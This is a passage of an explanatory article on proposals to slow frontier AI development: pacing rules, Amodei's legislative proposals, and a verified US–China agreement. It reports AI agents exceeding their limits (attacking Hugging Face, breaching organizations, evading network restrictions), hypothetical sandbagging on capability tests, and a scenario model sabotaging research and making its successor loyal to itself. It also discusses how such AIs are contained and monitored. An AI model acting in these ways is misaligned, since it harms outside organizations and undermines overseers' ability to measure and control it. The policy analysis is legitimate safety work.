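- **Plan B:** the US government backs the race and builds a lead of at least a year. It develops the most capable AIs that it can still control, then uses up the lead while they do alignment research. It works with cooperative AI projects and sabotages the others, including China's.
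- **Plan C:** one or more companies that are somewhat worried about alignment gather as much computing power as they can, so that they can afford to slow down later. The government does little.
- **Plan D:** the leading company isn't worried about alignment, though a handful of its employees work on the risks.

The slowdown ending begins roughly as Plan C and becomes something like Plan B when the president pools the computing power, though the lead is much shorter than Plan B calls for.

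Marsh clearly favors Plan A, and he prefers Plan B to Plans C and D, which he thinks are the most likely to happen. Under C or D, with no government oversight, he thinks it is extremely likely that at least one company will rush into building a misaligned superintelligence.

His main complaint about Plan B is that the race has no good ending. The United States could build an overwhelming advantage and impose its will on the rest of the world. It could hand control early to AIs that might be misaligned. China could see either of these coming and escalate, possibly to a world war. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of producing chips as enemies. Plan B also concentrates power, because leaders could more easily keep the best models to themselves in the name of national security.

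He also writes in the post that existential risks from AI or human takeover are "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B. He almost certainly meant "at most half", because the sentence before says that catastrophe is far easier to avoid under Plan A. If the risk under Plan B were 40%, "at most half" would put Plan A's at 20% or less, while the published wording puts it at 20% or more. The comparison is a judgment, and he shows no calculation for it.

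The ranking compares worlds in which each plan happens, but a government can only *try* for Plan A. Suppose the risk is 20% with a deal, 40% if the United States goes straight to Plan B, and 45% if talks fail, because pausing for them uses up some of the lead. Trying for a deal then lowers the overall risk if the chance of success is above 20%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why Marsh can recommend the plan he thinks least likely without contradicting himself. The answer would change if a deal were so unlikely, or the pause used up so much of the lead, that the attempt did more harm than good.

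### The argument that slowing down helps China

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, believes the United States is in a potentially existential race with China and that regulation will make the country fall behind, according to Fortune (2026). He reportedly told Trump that even voluntary testing of new models could become a licensing system in practice and slow their release.

Sacks is right that a country that slows down alone for longer than its lead will lose that lead, which is also why the authors want a deal. His argument doesn't rule out a slowdown shorter than the lead, and it doesn't apply to one that China joins and both sides can verify. It is strongest against Lifland's opening pause, which comes before any agreement. China might take the pause as a sign of good faith or use the time to catch up.

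The limited evidence on how China would react is discouraging. Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace and eventual coordination with China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development. But Amodei also asked for tighter restrictions on chip sales to China, so the newspaper may have been responding mainly to those. No American company or government has tried a full pause without such demands.

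Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the American lead is big enough to make this risk manageable. He also pointed out that Amodei has two other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is useful for anyone who objects to a slowdown because of China, since someone with no other objection should say yes.

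### What AI companies did in 2026

Several leading companies faced smaller versions of OpenBrain's choice in 2026. They made all of the following decisions themselves:

- **February:** Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.
- **August, OpenAI:** the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It said in its post *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, though The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still described the run as on hold in mid-September.
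- **August, Anthropic:** the company announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.
- **September:** OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to September 20, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI set no fixed length, and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards.
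- **September, GPT-6.1 Astra:** OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.
- **November:** Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve alignment and protect the model's weights better. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

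OpenAI's September pause comes closest to shelving Agent-4, because a model that can't use tools can't do much research. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a decision not to release it to customers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain also kept Agent-2 from the public, and that didn't slow its research.

The pauses of August and September came after something had visibly gone wrong, and GPT-6.1 Astra was held back because it failed tests. In AI 2027, Agent-4 causes no such incident at OpenBrain. It does its work and passes most of its tests, and it never tries to escape, because it expects to design its own successor. A company that slows down only after an accident would keep using it. Anthropic's November delay is therefore the more relevant precedent, even though it was short.

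The postponement also did little to delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland estimated the effect at two or three days, though he thinks his model's estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, with help from its existing models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone the training again if its safeguards weren't good enough in January. The six weeks may still be worthwhile if they prevent the theft of the next model, since a stolen model can wipe out a lead overnight.

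Anthropic is also trying out a rule that got less attention. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers can't use the model to make future models more capable, though they can use it for safety work. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period of fast progress, the first superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The rule has a larger effect than the longer delay because it limits the use of AI in AI research, which is also what OpenBrain's committee has to vote on.

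Competition limits how much a company can slow down alone. Freedom Bunker noted that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, and that Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So if Anthropic slows down by itself, it will probably lose its place to Google or OpenAI long before China catches up. Under its February policy, it might seldom have a big enough lead to pause.

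Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the August pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than case-by-case decisions by companies. Amodei seems to agree at least partly. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and wants binding rules because a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger everyone.

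## How could the US government slow its own AI companies?

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of late July 2026, asked for tools to slow automated AI research, not for a pause. They wanted governments to be able to "buy time" if AI began improving itself faster than people could understand or control it. Shivam reports in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

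The companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because a court might treat the deal as an illegal restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that the existing exemption for joint research gives only partial protection. The government would therefore have to permit the slowdown or require it.

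A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project put forward four ways to require it:

| Option | Rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement to the best models, including internal ones | Confirm, for example, that all computing power serves outside customers |
| Compute shares | For example, at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | Auditors inside the company check where the computing power goes |
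| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training about nine months ago | Auditors review what the newer models are doing |
| Risk limit | For example, at most 1% existential risk per company per month | Several outside assessors estimate the risk |

The authors assume the federal government enforces all four. They would introduce them roughly in this order, from simplest to most demanding, but would choose between the second and third.

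### A pause, then shares of computing power

AI companies need computing power to train better models and to run the experiments behind them. The government could pause progress by ordering companies to use all their computing power for inference for outside customers, which would keep existing products running. The authors regard this as a stopgap, and would consider skipping it if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

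The compute shares are a partial version of the same rule. A company with a million chips would have to use at least 700,000 to serve customers and at least 250,000 for published safety research. That leaves at most 50,000, or 5%, for everything else, including training new models, testing ideas and running the AIs that help with research.

The safety work has to be public because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. They could much more easily check whether the company published its code and results. A company that used this share to improve its models would be spending its own resources on research that its competitors could also use.

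Publication could also make the safety research less relevant, because a company might leave its best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it. The authors would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if all of it went to capabilities. They would allow some redactions and raise the minimum to 25% once the rules were working. Even then, they assume in their model that the published work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's computing power, which doubles the effective research share to 10%.

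Companies could also relabel research as customer service, for example by letting a friendly start-up use their best model for AI research and then buying the results. The AI Futures Project admits that a company might bribe officials to overlook misused computing power, but thinks such corruption would be easier to catch than a biased judgment about risk. That is probably true of outright cheating, but less so of the start-up arrangement, because auditors would have to judge whether the start-up was really independent.

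Fixed shares also restrict companies less as they grow. If a company's computing power doubled every year, its 5% would equal 20% of its original computing power after two years. The authors would have the government measure the models' capabilities regularly and raise the minimums if progress was too fast. They suggest using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, plus some private tests. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing what it can do.

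The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September 2026 podcast discussion, that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. In November, Pachocki suggested that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to agree on a limit and stay below it until they can understand and monitor AI better. The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that he didn't say what the limit should be. Perplexity also misses many of the skills that a model gains in later stages of training.

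### Only older models for AI research

Under the third option, companies could train and sell new models as fast as they liked, but couldn't use them for AI research until about nine months after training. A common measure of a model's ability is its task horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. If horizons double every four months, they grow almost fivefold in nine months, so the newest model allowed for AI research would have a horizon about a fifth as long as that of the newest model overall.

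Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait, and Amodei wants Congress to require one of 60 to 90 days. If the newest model has a horizon of 20 hours, the waiting periods compare as follows:

| Waiting period | Where it comes from | Horizon of the newest model allowed for research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's experiment | About 18.5 hours |
| 60 days | Amodei's lower figure | About 14 hours |
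| 90 days | Amodei's higher figure | About 12 hours |
| 9 months | AI Futures Project | About 4 hours |

The rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If horizons doubled every two months, the nine-month lag would limit researchers to AIs with about one twenty-third the horizon of the newest ones. If progress were slow, the lag would make little difference, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object.

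The lag would also delay when a model like Agent-4 could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets Agent-3 in March 2027 and uses it immediately. Under this rule, OpenBrain would have had to wait until December. The authors expect that companies would usually release models to the public before using them for their own research, the opposite of what OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

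An auditor would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic's 14-day rule for letting the company itself decide what counts as exempt safety work. The AI Futures Project would also like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies found them too easy to exploit. Safety researchers would then have to use older models too.

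Regulators would also need to define when training ends. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is designed to keep learning indefinitely, so a waiting period that began when training ended would either prevent the company from ever using it or have to be applied to each update separately.

### A limit on risk

The fourth option is to limit the danger directly, since slower progress is only a means of reducing it. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in a coming period. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates for each company to stay below a limit.

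At the example limit of 1% a month, one company would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe over a year, and three companies would together have about a 30% chance. The authors call their 1% figure "enormously high" and compare it to aviation, where US regulators allow at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

They arrived at 1% a month by working backwards. They assume that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. They put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at about 40% if the United States uses risk limits while staying ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is about 42%.

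But a slowdown should make the dangerous period longer than 18 months. If it lasted 30 months, three companies at the limit would have about a 60% chance of catastrophe, and the monthly limit would have to be a bit below 0.6% to bring the total risk back to 40%. Companies don't have to use their whole allowance, and the authors expect the limit to vary over time. Still, a monthly limit alone gives companies no reason to keep the dangerous period short, so the government would also need to limit the total risk.

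In August, the authors thought a well-run version of this option would be the best of the four. A company could stay under the limit by withdrawing a misbehaving model, paying for better monitoring, or using a design that was safer but ten times less efficient. It could also go faster when it had good evidence that this was safe. Compute shares reward none of this, and most of the delay they cause comes while models are still relatively weak. The authors would rather have the delay later, when the danger is greater and AIs can help more with safety research.

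The main difficulty is that assessors would have to produce numbers that nobody yet knows how to estimate reliably. METR has assessed several companies' risks with their cooperation, but its report gave no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias in an estimate would be hard to prove. The authors think compute rules are safer in this respect because every company has to meet the same percentages.

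Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised a similar objection to Amodei's proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the regulator is the single point of failure, since Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep smaller ones out. Applying the rules only to a few leading companies would limit the harm to small ones but wouldn't protect a leading company from a hostile president.

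### Inspectors inside the companies

Apart from the simplest kind of pause, all of these rules depend on outsiders who can see what happens inside a company. As the first step in his September essay, Amodei wants every leading company to have a permanent team of outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices and training as well as its finished models. They could publish their main findings without company edits, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, a Bulgarian report on the essay. Anthropic committed to this, and The Indian Express reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

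Mowshowitz wrote after Amodei's second essay that the companies had given evaluators some access but less than they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Partial access is a bigger problem for enforcement than for research, because an evaluator who sees 90% of a company's computing power can learn a lot about its models but can't confirm that the company uses only 5% of the total to improve them.

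Few organizations could audit the companies. ChinaTalk's discussion describes METR as having a monopoly on trust, and puts the budget of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at $10 million. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year. The AI Futures Project suggests that AIs could do some of the auditing. A copy of an AI could inspect confidential records and report only whether the company had complied, and the auditors could then wipe its memory. But as with the logs in Kastner's scenario, somebody would first have to make sure that the AI wasn't loyal to the company.

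### Legal authority and timing

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation". A commenter on its blog objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability limits. The president would probably have to use the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and nobody has ever used either to slow a technology. The Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that the second law doesn't authorize peacetime tariffs, and it counted the lack of any precedent against the government.

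The commenter's objection seems right. Companies could reassign their chips quickly, but if they refused, the government might have to win a lawsuit or pass a law first. The authors acknowledge that some of their proposals may need Congress. A voluntary start would avoid this problem for as long as every leading company cooperated.

They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time that companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting immediately would clearly be good, while others expect it to be neutral or only slightly good. Starting early uses up some of the US lead over China, and much of the time it gains comes while models are still weak. But if the government waits until everyone agrees that companies have reached the milestone, the companies may already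 have passed more dangerous ones.

They all want a moderate trial now. They would begin by having companies use 5–20% of their computing power for published safety work, partly because nobody knows exactly what the publication rules should be. The trial would be useful even if AI research never speeds up much, because it would still produce public safety research.

### Would China gain?

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American advances to learn from. They learn a great deal from American models and research, partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

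ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, supports this. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, and the article estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow so closely behind. The estimate starts from the top American companies' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power, which should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets Chinese companies make up about half of that. The article concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

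The conclusion is less certain under a rule as strict as the AI Futures Project's example. If American companies could use only 5% of their computing power to improve their models, that share would be about 0.8 times the Chinese companies' total computing power. Chinese companies also need computing power to serve customers, so the Americans might still have more for research, but they would lose most of their advantage. They could probably follow such a rule for months, but not for many years unless China accepted similar limits.

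American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. To the extent that the safeguards work, Chinese companies are already losing this help, so a government estimating how many months an American slowdown would delay them shouldn't include the delay the safeguards already cause.

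The risk of theft is a better reason to slow down. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead if it slowed its research while rapidly improving security. If China still came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again, but this would work only if American intelligence agencies noticed in time.

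ChinaTalk also considers letting companies build at full speed but making them wait longer before releasing new models. This would give China less to copy without reducing the American lead much. But it wouldn't slow the dangerous research, and it would increase the secrecy that worries Kokotajlo.

### Set thresholds first

Fist and colleagues, whose report appeared a day after the AI Futures Project's post, propose waiting for a clearer sign of danger. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and at what point. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, making automated research safer, or helping society withstand attacks.

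These are nearly the same uses that the AI Futures Project wants to require with its 70% and 25% minimums. The proposals differ mainly in when the shift happens and how strong it is. Fist and colleagues prefer incentives, and think that AI could still improve much faster than today under their approach. They want to prevent big jumps in dangerous abilities from coming every day or week. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop guidelines, and don't set the thresholds themselves.

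They are also less sure that a slowdown would be worthwhile. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan stress that advanced AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labor. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms, especially if the government regulates badly. They therefore favor measures that do little harm if the danger proves small, don't penalize careful companies, and don't create powers that officials are likely to misuse. A risk limit would have trouble meeting the last condition.

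If automated research is disappointing, their approach is clearly better, because the country would lose very little. It is worse if research speeds up suddenly, since officials would have to detect the threshold, agree that a company had crossed it and get the company to move its resources within weeks. They still want the government to prepare in advance, partly because they fear a frightened public would otherwise demand crude measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

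### Amodei's proposals and Lifland's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was beginning to help build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what uncontrolled agents might do. The Indian Express reported his warning that within six to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called for embedded evaluators, then for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

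The second essay, from November 30, was about legislation. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, which would close the gap for internal models in the California and New York laws. He also wants mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, and government power to block both releases and internal use. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

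His waiting period of 60 to 90 days is meant to stop AIs from building their successors without human involvement. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

In his reply the next day, Lifland supported the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators. He also supported the blocking power, though he expects disputes over how the government uses it, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

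He thinks the waiting period is a good idea but too short. He estimates that it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The disagreement over length could shrink if the agency extended the wait to about nine months.

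They also disagree about the main tool. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He cites a recent AI Futures Project post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The post marks a clear change from August, when the project's ideal was a risk limit. The change makes sense as long as nobody can estimate the risk well. A cap slows careful and careless companies equally, but an auditor can check compliance without first deciding whether a model is safe.

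Lifland and Amodei disagree most deeply about what domestic rules can achieve. Lifland's reading is that Amodei thinks the United States can probably make the risk very small without China's help, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Lifland thinks that would probably take an international agreement.

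## How would the proposed slowdown agreement with China work?

*AI 2040: Plan A* contains the recommendations that *AI 2027* had promised. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project recommends the agreement, but the consequences it describes, such as AIs taking over most jobs in the mid-2030s, are predictions rather than recommendations.

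Marsh described the basic deal of verified limits in December 2025. The 2026 scenario lays out year by year how it might happen.

The deal also comes at a much earlier stage of AI development than in *AI 2027*. In that scenario's slowdown ending, American and Chinese officials discuss verification in December 2027 and at first agree on nothing. They sign a treaty only in 2028, after OpenBrain has built superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, they make the deal about a year before AI fully automates coding. A project member wrote in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open questions, that an even earlier start would be better, because secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal came once AI was rapidly improving itself.

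### The stages of the plan

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and temporarily stop frontier development |
| 2030 | The monitoring equipment is ready |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models under a shared limit on capabilities |
| About 2035 to 2040 | Development pauses at the level of top human experts while AIs work on alignment |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to aligned AIs, and superintelligence follows |

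In Plan A's scenario, a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s leads the US government to conclude that it can't control AI while the race continues. Slowing down alone would help China, so the president proposes rules for both countries. Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the plan but speaks only for himself, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the authors made the American government unusually wise but tried to make all other countries behave realistically, which includes cheating when that benefits them. China accepts partly because its leaders have similar fears, and partly because they are losing the race and would prefer a tie.

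Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then go back to training models. The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. Other countries that have major AI programs or help make chips join the agreement. In return for following the rules, they get data centers, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, note that each country regulates its own companies and can check on the others, without a global regulator.

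In the slowdown scenario, economic growth still reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments use tradable permits for computing power to limit it to one doubling a year. They need a limit because uneven growth could start a new arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3%. If they are right, the 2030s would look very different, though the limits on training could still work.

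AI development pauses around 2035, when AIs match or beat the best human experts. The authors chose this level because they think people can contain such AIs even if some are misaligned. They don't think this is true of superintelligence. The AIs run in data centers with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior and report it to people. Without a race, companies have no reason to adopt the unreadable reasoning that OpenBrain gave Agent-3.

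The AIs then spend about five years on alignment research. The authors would pause at a lower level if containment fails at this one, and would extend the pause if alignment takes longer. In 2040 the governments are confident enough to give aligned AIs control of things like nuclear weapons, while people keep making everyday policy. If a president tried to use the weapons in a coup, the AI would refuse. Alexander says superintelligence follows so soon mainly for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs asked for until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

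Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out the whole plan. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Publishing the research

The proposal's most radical rule is "total research transparency". AI companies would publish how they train their models and what happens on the computers they use for research. Roughly speaking, anyone could see what a company's researchers see and run any experiment those researchers can run. Customers' conversations would stay private, and the models' weights would stay secret, even from the company's own researchers.

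The two governments would regulate through this rule. Each could see what the other's companies were doing and object to anything that looked dangerous, and the two could perhaps agree to ban it. The rule would also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so no small group would have the only powerful AIs. This is almost the opposite of the merger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Planned Obsolescence, the blog of a METR employee, describes what evaluators lack today. METR had to send companies a list of questions, each with an obvious link to misalignment, rather than ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the blogger compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. In METR's first test from inside a company, only one employee could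 know the details, and for three weeks he had to avoid hinting to his manager how it was going.

If the research were public, evaluators wouldn't have to guess in advance what would matter. Regulators could also write looser rules, because outsiders would notice when a company violated the spirit of one. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at spotting violations, since they have the expertise and a strong incentive to complain.

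The blog also acknowledges that this would make the companies lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States lose much of its lead over China. The METR employee expects that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

The authors also want to slow research on algorithms by having companies publish it, because a company gains less from an invention that its competitors can copy. Critics doubt that this would slow research much, since researchers like to publish and companies might attract better ones by letting them. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, found this argument compelling when a podcast host raised it, and said that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

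A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan described how regulation might go. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom are busy with complaints about bias and an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time it starts talking to India, European and American companies have apparently copied the method. Two months later, there are signs that the method makes models more likely to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to ban something their companies already use. The reader guessed that regulators couldn't slow progress by more than a factor of two this way.

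This is a serious problem for the plan, because regulators can count chips far more easily than they can judge ideas. Governments also couldn't take back an idea once it was published. If somebody published a much more efficient way to train AI, people could use it to improve models whose weights are already public.

### Checking the data centers

To trust the deal, each government has to know that the other's declared chips are doing only what the rules allow, and that no large number of chips is hidden elsewhere.

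The first step would be a registry of AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of those two. The two governments would order the companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would watch the factories. Most existing chips are in data centers that are too large and use too much electricity to hide. Officials could trace most of the rest through sales records.

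The chips would then move to licensed data centers that the other side can inspect. At first the inspectors might have only crude tools, like those in *Article VII* of a draft treaty by another group, If Anyone Builds It. For example, inspectors could limit how fast chips communicate. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so a data center with this limit could keep serving customers but couldn't train a new frontier model. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

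Slow connections don't prove that a data center is running an approved model, so inspectors could also record a sample of the data going in and out, run the approved model on the same inputs, and compare the results. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of such a system, which the company is building on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another start-up, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. Both companies are describing their own field, and one rack is very small compared with the world's data centers.

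Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. Alexander writes that the technology would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that countries could probably verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. To reach a deal in 2029 and have working equipment in 2030, governments would therefore have to pay for much of the engineering before they had agreed on anything.

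Military sites would be harder to inspect. Commenters on *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* disagreed about whether a government would ever let foreign inspectors into classified data centers. One suggested keeping such sites from getting enough chips to matter. That fits Plan A, where every AI chip is supposed to be in an open site, but both countries' militaries would have to give up secret AI data centers of any size.

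### What a hidden project could achieve

Neither side would find every chip. Alexander reports that the authors expect to locate 98.5% of existing ones. According to the plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence if it began a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and the United States enforced the deal competently. The authors give this range an 80% probability.

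In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that is used for AI research, so the secret project has about 1/200 of the research computing power. A reader was baffled that it would take the project until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, when the open companies had been about a year away. An author replied that progress depends heavily on computing power and the secret project has very little.

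The branch may be too reassuring. The supplement's median estimate, again according to a reader, was 1.5 million H100s, three times as many. An author pointed out that this figure leaves out the chance that someone discovers the project after it starts, and the authors expect lie detectors and better monitoring to make discovery very likely by 2040. But *Additional research for Plan A* says the team had different intuitions on the subject and remains quite unsure.

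The estimate also depends on AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. One reader argued that a human brain needs no more computing power than a single H100, so a project that found equally efficient algorithms could run more than a million artificial brains. The authors would respond to this risk by letting computing power grow in the open while holding back algorithms, because a secret project can copy a published algorithm but can't easily get more chips. Commenters also thought chips mostly fail after about five years, which would be a serious problem for a project that couldn't buy replacements.

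### Keeping the data centers destructible

Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, warns that the growth in computing power creates a new danger, because companies could quickly switch the extra chips to AI research if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo agrees that a renewed race would go faster and might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as it would have had without the deal.

The authors' solution is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal, so that a collapse would return both to roughly where they started. The United States might build its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China might build its own, apparently in Canada. When a reader objected that Mongolia has only about two gigawatts of electricity, an author replied that AI will need new power stations anyway, and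 they could as well be built there. In 2025, Schmidt, Wang and a co-author had proposed a similar deterrent called mutually assured AI malfunction. The co-author complained that the plan didn't credit it, and the plan's authors apologized and promised a footnote.

If the world's 200 million H100s doubled every year for five years, a secret project's 500,000 chips would fall from 0.25% of the total to less than 0.01%. But if the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, the open companies would have 32 times as many chips for the race. The authors' approach makes cheating much harder, but it also makes a collapse much worse unless the threat of destruction works.

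The threat of bombing data centers would work best against a country that openly leaves the deal. One reader thought a country was more likely to cheat quietly, staying below the level that justifies an attack. By this reader's account, the transparency supplement admits that a cheater could hide research inside the data that inspectors monitor. The deal is at best partly reversible, because bombing data centers can't undo the published research or take back the knowledge of the dozens of companies that had caught up.

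*Additional research for Plan A* suggests a variant that limits computing power instead of algorithms. It would be easier to enforce and would leave less capacity for a sudden jump in AI progress if the agreement broke down. One person who worked on the scenario thinks this limit could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. But a secret project would be larger relative to the open ones. The choice of what to limit deserves more attention than the exact dates, because it determines which of the plan's two main risks is greater.

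### How long the agreement could last

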